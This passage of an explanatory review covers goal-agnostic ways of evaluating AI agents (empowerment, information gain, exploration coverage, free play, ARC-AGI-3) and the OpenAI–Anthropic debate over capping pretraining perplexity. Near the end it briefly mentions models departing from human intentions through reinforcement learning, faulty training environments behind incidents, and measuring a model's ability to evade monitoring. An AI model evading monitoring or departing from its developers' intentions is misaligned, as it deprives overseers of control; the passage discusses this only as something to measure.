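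Song and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could test this, but they would need many more agents. If the true correlation were 0.39, a study would need about 49 agents in the same environment for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Varying prompts, scaffolds and memory settings could supply some of these agents, as it did in the games, but testing many different models would better show whether the measure can compare models.

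## Other measures without a set goal: exploration, information gain and prediction

Empowerment is one of several measures that don't require a set goal. Researchers who train game-playing agents have long used such measures as substitutes for reward. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) tested how well three of them track success. Their data covered 26 agent-game pairings and 2.1 billion steps, far more than Song and colleagues had, but none of the agents used a language model.

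### Input entropy and information gain

Three of the games were Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge), and the fourth was a version of Minecraft that rewards collecting wood. One agent pressed buttons at random, one did nothing, and one was trained to raise its game score. The other four were "curious" agents, which earn an internal reward for reaching things they can't yet predict. There were two designs of curious agent, each trained with and without the game score. Only one of these designs played Minecraft, so there are 26 pairings of agent and game, not 28.

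Matusch and colleagues shrank every screen to an 8-by-8 grid with four shades of grey, so that similar screens counted as the same one. They could then count how often each action on each screen led to each next screen. From these counts they computed empowerment one step ahead and two other measures:

- *Input entropy* is the entropy of the screens the agent saw, the same idea as Song and colleagues' visitation entropy.
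- *Information gain* is the amount that a run reveals about how the environment works. The evaluator starts without knowing which screen follows each action, and calculates how much the run reduces that uncertainty.

The lamp shop's menu shows how information gain differs from empowerment. If the evaluator knows only that each of the four links opens one of four pages, the uncertainty is 2 bits per link, or 8 bits in all. The first click on Orders removes 2 bits and later ones remove none, so an agent that always clicks Orders gains 2 bits over the whole run, while one that tries every link gains 8. With empowerment, by contrast, an agent that clicks at random can keep scoring 2 bits per click indefinitely.

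Information gain measures what an observer could learn from the record, which may be more than the agent learned, so a random agent with no memory can score well. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest information gain and input entropy, probably because turning the camera at random produces many different images.

Matusch and colleagues compared the three measures with the game's own reward and with similarity to human play. For similarity, they divided the number of different screens that both the agent and human players saw by the number that either saw. These are the correlations over all 26 pairings:

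| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | – |

Matusch and colleagues conclude that measures like input entropy may be better than game rewards for designing agents that behave like people. Input entropy had a correlation of 0.89 with human similarity, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures depend on which screens an agent reached. Even the most human-like agents shared only about 3.5% of their screens with the human players. It's also unclear what instructions the players had.

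Empowerment came last on both counts, but it may measure something the other two don't. Input entropy and information gain are nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.95, while empowerment's correlations with them are 0.66 and 0.55.

### The effect of an idle agent

On τ-bench, an agent that does nothing is a counterexample to the link between empowerment and success. In these games it has the opposite effect. The idle agent earns no reward and has no empowerment, so including it makes the two look more closely related. The table shows correlations with task reward, recomputed from the values that Matusch and colleagues published for each agent:

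| Game | Empowerment, all agents | Empowerment, without the idle agent | Input entropy, all agents | Input entropy, without the idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Seaquest | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.28 | −0.13 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.00 | −0.33 | 0.19 | −0.12 |

(The published Minecraft rewards are rounded too coarsely for this calculation.) With only six or seven agents per game, none of these figures is reliable by itself, but four of the six correlations are negative without the idle agent. Much of the positive result may therefore only mean that active agents earn more than an idle one.

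In Breakout, the random agent had the highest empowerment. Nearly every button moves the paddle, and Matusch and colleagues measured empowerment only one step ahead. The earlier menu example gave reason to expect this weakness in short horizons, and Song and colleagues' longer horizon should reduce it.

The method would work well for language-model agents. Researchers could store runs by many agents, including idle and random ones, and compute several measures from the same records. The correlations apply less well, partly because these agents learned by trial and error and the records include their clumsy early attempts. Shrinking the screens also worked because a paddle is still visible in an 8-by-8 picture, but the difference between order numbers 1047 and 1052 would be lost. Input entropy, the best of the three measures here, did worse than empowerment in Song and colleagues' web and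 customer-service tests.

### Exploring before there is a task

A more direct way to evaluate an agent without a goal is to let it explore and then check what it found. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, did this in three text-based worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. Their test has four steps:

1. A program reads the world's internal data and lists the places, objects and possible actions that an explorer should discover. It then filters the list for relevance.
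2. The agent gets up to 100 actions and an instruction to be curious and understand the environment, but no task.
3. Its *exploration checkpoint coverage* is the number of listed items it found, divided by the number on the list. Opening a drawer, for example, earns credit for the discovery that the drawer opens.
4. The agent writes a summary of what it learned. A small model, Qwen3-4B, then attempts ordinary tasks with and without the summary.

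Using the same small model for every set of tasks means that differences in the last step come from the explorer's summary. These are the averages over the three worlds:

| Explorer | Coverage | Change in later task success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
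| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Without a summary, Qwen3-4B completed 23.4% of the tasks, so Claude's notes raised its success rate by more than a third. Notes from the five smaller explorers lowered it slightly. Among those five, notes from explorers with higher coverage tended to lower it more (rank correlation −0.5), so the coverage score seems to be informative only when the differences are large. The last column also depends on how well the explorer writes, since two agents could find the same things and leave notes of very different quality.

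Training on tasks reduced coverage for both Qwen models. In one bedroom, a task-trained model replied "done" after one look around and found none of the items on the list. A model trained on a mixture of tasks and free exploration took 49 steps in the same room and found 87% of the items. It discovered, for example, that it could carry only one object at a time. Qwen3-4B also completed more ordinary tasks after mixed training (77.2%) than after training on tasks alone (73.9%). Exploring first raised the 77.2% to 79.5%.

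Coverage is calculated like a milestone score and has some of the same problems. The explorer has no task, but Ye and colleagues still decided what counts as a discovery. In the household environment, their list includes all the objects that the tasks require. An agent would get no credit for finding something useful that wasn't on the list. The method also needs access to the environment's internal data, which evaluators don't have for a live website.

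### Thirty hours without a task

When agents choose their own activities, evaluators may have no list of tasks to score them against. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent built on Qwen3-4B invent its own tasks, and they could judge the results only by describing them. The agent often repeated itself and favoured exercises common in training data, such as writing a calculator, a password generator or a leap-year checker.

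Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, found a way to measure free activity. They put 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had no task for 30 hours, although their instructions described them as curious and easily bored. Every hour, each island was reset and its agent lost its working context but kept its written notes. The agents built towers, drew pictures with the cubes, bowled with the rock, and ran experiments on the island's physics.

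Afterwards, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four goals that it hadn't seen before, with an hour for each, and compared it with agents that had blank notes:

- *Build as many five-block towers as possible.* Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of the 13 newcomers. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.
- *Put objects on the highest peak.* The experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and the newcomers 3.5.
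- *Throw a block onto that peak from the ground.* Three experienced agents failed, as did more than half of the newcomers.
- *Build the tallest tower.* The two groups did about equally well.

The twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to know that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of this from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other three goals didn't change. False notes can also hurt performance. Another agent had wrongly written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted the claim.

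Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it mid-jump. The island's designers didn't know that their simulator allowed this. Song and colleagues hope to catch this kind of discovery with goal-agnostic measurement, but nobody used a goal-agnostic score to detect this one. Cloos and colleagues had complete recordings and the agents' notes in plain English, and they used a goal, landing a block on the peak, to measure how much the trick helped. Without the trick, one agent took 19 minutes to do this instead of one minute.

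The experiment measures what an agent learned from its time on the island, so it doesn't rank models by ability. It also compares free activity only with no experience, and thirty hours of set exercises might have taught the agents more.

### Goals that exist but are not told

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games, each with a definite goal but no instructions. The agent has to work out from experience what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC-AGI-3 scores agents on reaching goals they aren't told, whereas Song and colleagues told their agents the goals but didn't include the goals in the score. The benchmark therefore isn't goal-agnostic, but it does test whether an agent can learn how an unfamiliar environment works.

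ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, scores agents on how many levels they complete and how many actions they need compared with people. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking for longer doesn't lower an agent's score. At launch in March 2026, as The Decoder reported, the scoring squared the agent's efficiency. If the human baseline for a level was 20 actions and the agent took 40, its efficiency was 50% and it earned 25%. Aimless exploration therefore lowers the score, so an agent that tries everything would do badly on this benchmark even though it would do well on Ye and colleagues' coverage score.

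The baseline was originally the second-best human result on each level, so lucky guesses by one or two players could set a standard that careful reasoning couldn't match. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a change to a more typical result, and the baseline is now the median among people who completed the level.

The best model scored 0.37% at launch. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scores up to 99.9%. The easier baseline explains very little of the rise. Even if that baseline doubled the number of actions allowed on every level, squaring would multiply a score by at most four, raising 0.37% to about 1.5%. In one test run, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

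Astra's best score depended heavily on the scaffold. It was 62.7% with a standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. The model and the games were the same, so most of the gap seems to come from how much the agent could remember.

ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, since the games follow fixed rules and have definite endings. The best agents also score near the maximum, at least with the more generous scaffold, so a test with hidden goals can become too easy to rank them, as tests with stated goals can.

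### Predicting text

All the measures so far need an agent and an environment. Text prediction needs neither. During the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Evaluators can test this on text the model hasn't seen:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Measuring perplexity requires choosing a text, but not writing a task or deciding what counts as success.

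In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a huge amount of data. Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone.

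OpenAI also released its own results, measured on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news article. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

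Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that a measure like this has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. It might also be a better thing to cap than computing power. A METR employee, speaking personally in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A cap on computing power would not limit those gains, but a cap on loss would limit the ones that improve pretraining.

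### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve and a response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes them.

First, loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains models to solve problems and write code. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's combined capability score is 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, scoring 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

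Second, a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) raises the same concern and suggests that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one token in a hundred contains a Z and each of these tokens adds 6 to the model's total loss, the average loss per token rises by 0.06, which would make a model with a loss of 0.70 look like one with a loss of 0.76.

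Third, limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's data support the first objection. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. METR's time horizons doubled several times in that period. He adds that pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so loss may be a better guide to progress in 2026 than before.

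A model's loss also doesn't depend on the scaffold around it, so it is the same for the GPT-6 Astra agent that scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and the one that scored 99.9%.

The two sides are closer than the headlines imply. Pachocki's proposal already includes "other measurements", and, according to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki lists its omission of later training as a weakness. Kaplan would keep loss and also measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good but worse than some other ways of slowing development, and would include it in a larger set of rules. The two sides still disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

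A common limit would also need a common scale. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so Kaplan says that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A shared test text would help, but the companies also use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. The companies could get around this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

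Even with a common scale, someone would have to decide which loss is too low, and what a model at 0.70 will be able to do can't be inferred from the loss alone. After OpenAI released its graph, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Evaluators still have to give the models tasks to find out.
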